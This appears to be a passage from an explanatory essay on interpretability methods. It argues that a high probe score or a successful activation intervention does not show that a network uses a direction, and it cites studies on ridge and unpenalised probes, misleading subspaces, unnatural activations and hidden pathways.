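A high probe score does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads, even if the score beats a good baseline. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, adds strong decodability as a level of evidence between being decodable and being used. A property is strongly decodable if the probe still works, without refitting, when the researcher changes the inputs that the property depends on.

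Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how far apart reading and steering can be. They fitted probes for birth year to 8,000 names at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. They then took pairs of people and, along the probe's direction only, replaced one person's activation with the other's. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts after "was born in 19" should move to the other person's. The table gives mean squared errors, with birth years rescaled to a variance of 1 in the first column and decades in the second:

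| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the predicted decade after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the exchange itself | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The most accurate probe had no effect at all, since 13.7 is also the error with no intervention. The formula for the weights explains why. Along each main direction of variation, ridge regression gives the weight

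w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between the activation and the birth year, σ² is the variance of the activation, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. A direction unrelated to birth year still has a small covariance by chance, typically σ/√n. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about 1/(σ√n). With 8,000 names, that is 0.01 if σ is 1, but 11 if σ is 0.001. The probe relies heavily on directions in which the activations hardly move. A penalty stops this by keeping the divisor from getting too small.

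Testing on new names would have revealed the problem with this probe, because its error rose to 0.38 while the ridge probe's barely changed. But Emneby and colleagues found a harder case in a small transformer that tracks the hidden state of a random process. There the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error even on held-out sequences, yet edits along its directions still did almost nothing. Relying on held-out accuracy, the standard safeguard, would have meant trusting the wrong probe.

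This partly supports Kutluozen and colleagues' interest in variance. A direction can't influence the output if activations never vary along it, but high variance doesn't mean that a direction is related to the concept. In Llama-2, the ridge direction had a variance of 3.8, while the direction of greatest variation had a variance of about 25,600 and contributed little to the probe.

The same reasoning applies to the components of a truth probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* found that components chosen by both how active they are and how well they align with the probe's weights flipped the model's output nearly three times as often as components chosen by alignment alone.

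A statistically significant probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the direction the probe found. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested directions for the tendency to abandon an answer in three models. In the first, the probe scored 0.632, clearly better than on shuffled labels, but removing its direction changed nothing. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in the second model also changed nothing. In the third, removing a direction that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a general threshold, but the results suggest that a barely significant probe is a poor starting point for an intervention.

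### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

A successful intervention can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three neurons. Suppose that for an input x the neurons are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network ignores h₁, and h₂ never varies, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

Suppose x = 3 and we replace the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from x = 5. This adds 1 to both h₁ and h₂, so the neurons become (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 + 3 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The intervention used the variation in h₁, which the network ignores, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive. The changed output makes it look as if the intervention found where the network stores x, but it did not.

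One check is to compare the effect of replacing one direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that in a language-model experiment by Makelov and colleagues, swapping one misleading direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's entire output changed it by 8%. But a direction Makelov's team considered genuine also had a larger effect than the full replacement, so the check isn't decisive. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

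*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often create activations the model would never produce. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. An intervention that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

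This can happen with the difference between two averages, the direction that worked best for truth. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the difference moved an input from class B to class A as intended, but it did so by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural member of either class. With one more input from the context, the same edit could produce a third class, C, even when the context was at a level that would not normally produce C. A researcher who tested only the original context would miss this side effect.

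Unnatural activations can be harmless, since the later layers may ignore the difference. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to identify the harmful cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. Switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them.

Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether an intervention worked properly. In a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked properly. Liu and Chen did better by holding later neurons within their usual ranges and checking whether the effect disappeared. This check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed neurons outside those ranges, but it was much less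 reliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

Interventions were especially prone to the problem when their direction was found by optimising the output. When Liu and Chen trained such directions with the easily detected pathways in place, 81% to 100% of the successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had deliberately kept the intervention from using the directions most likely to be genuine.

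This objection is weaker against the Othello edits than against most others. An accidental pathway is as unlikely as a random push to produce every legal move for an altered board. It could much more easily change a single answer, such as from "FALSE" to "TRUE". The Othello edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a game, where they probably produced activations the model never has in play.
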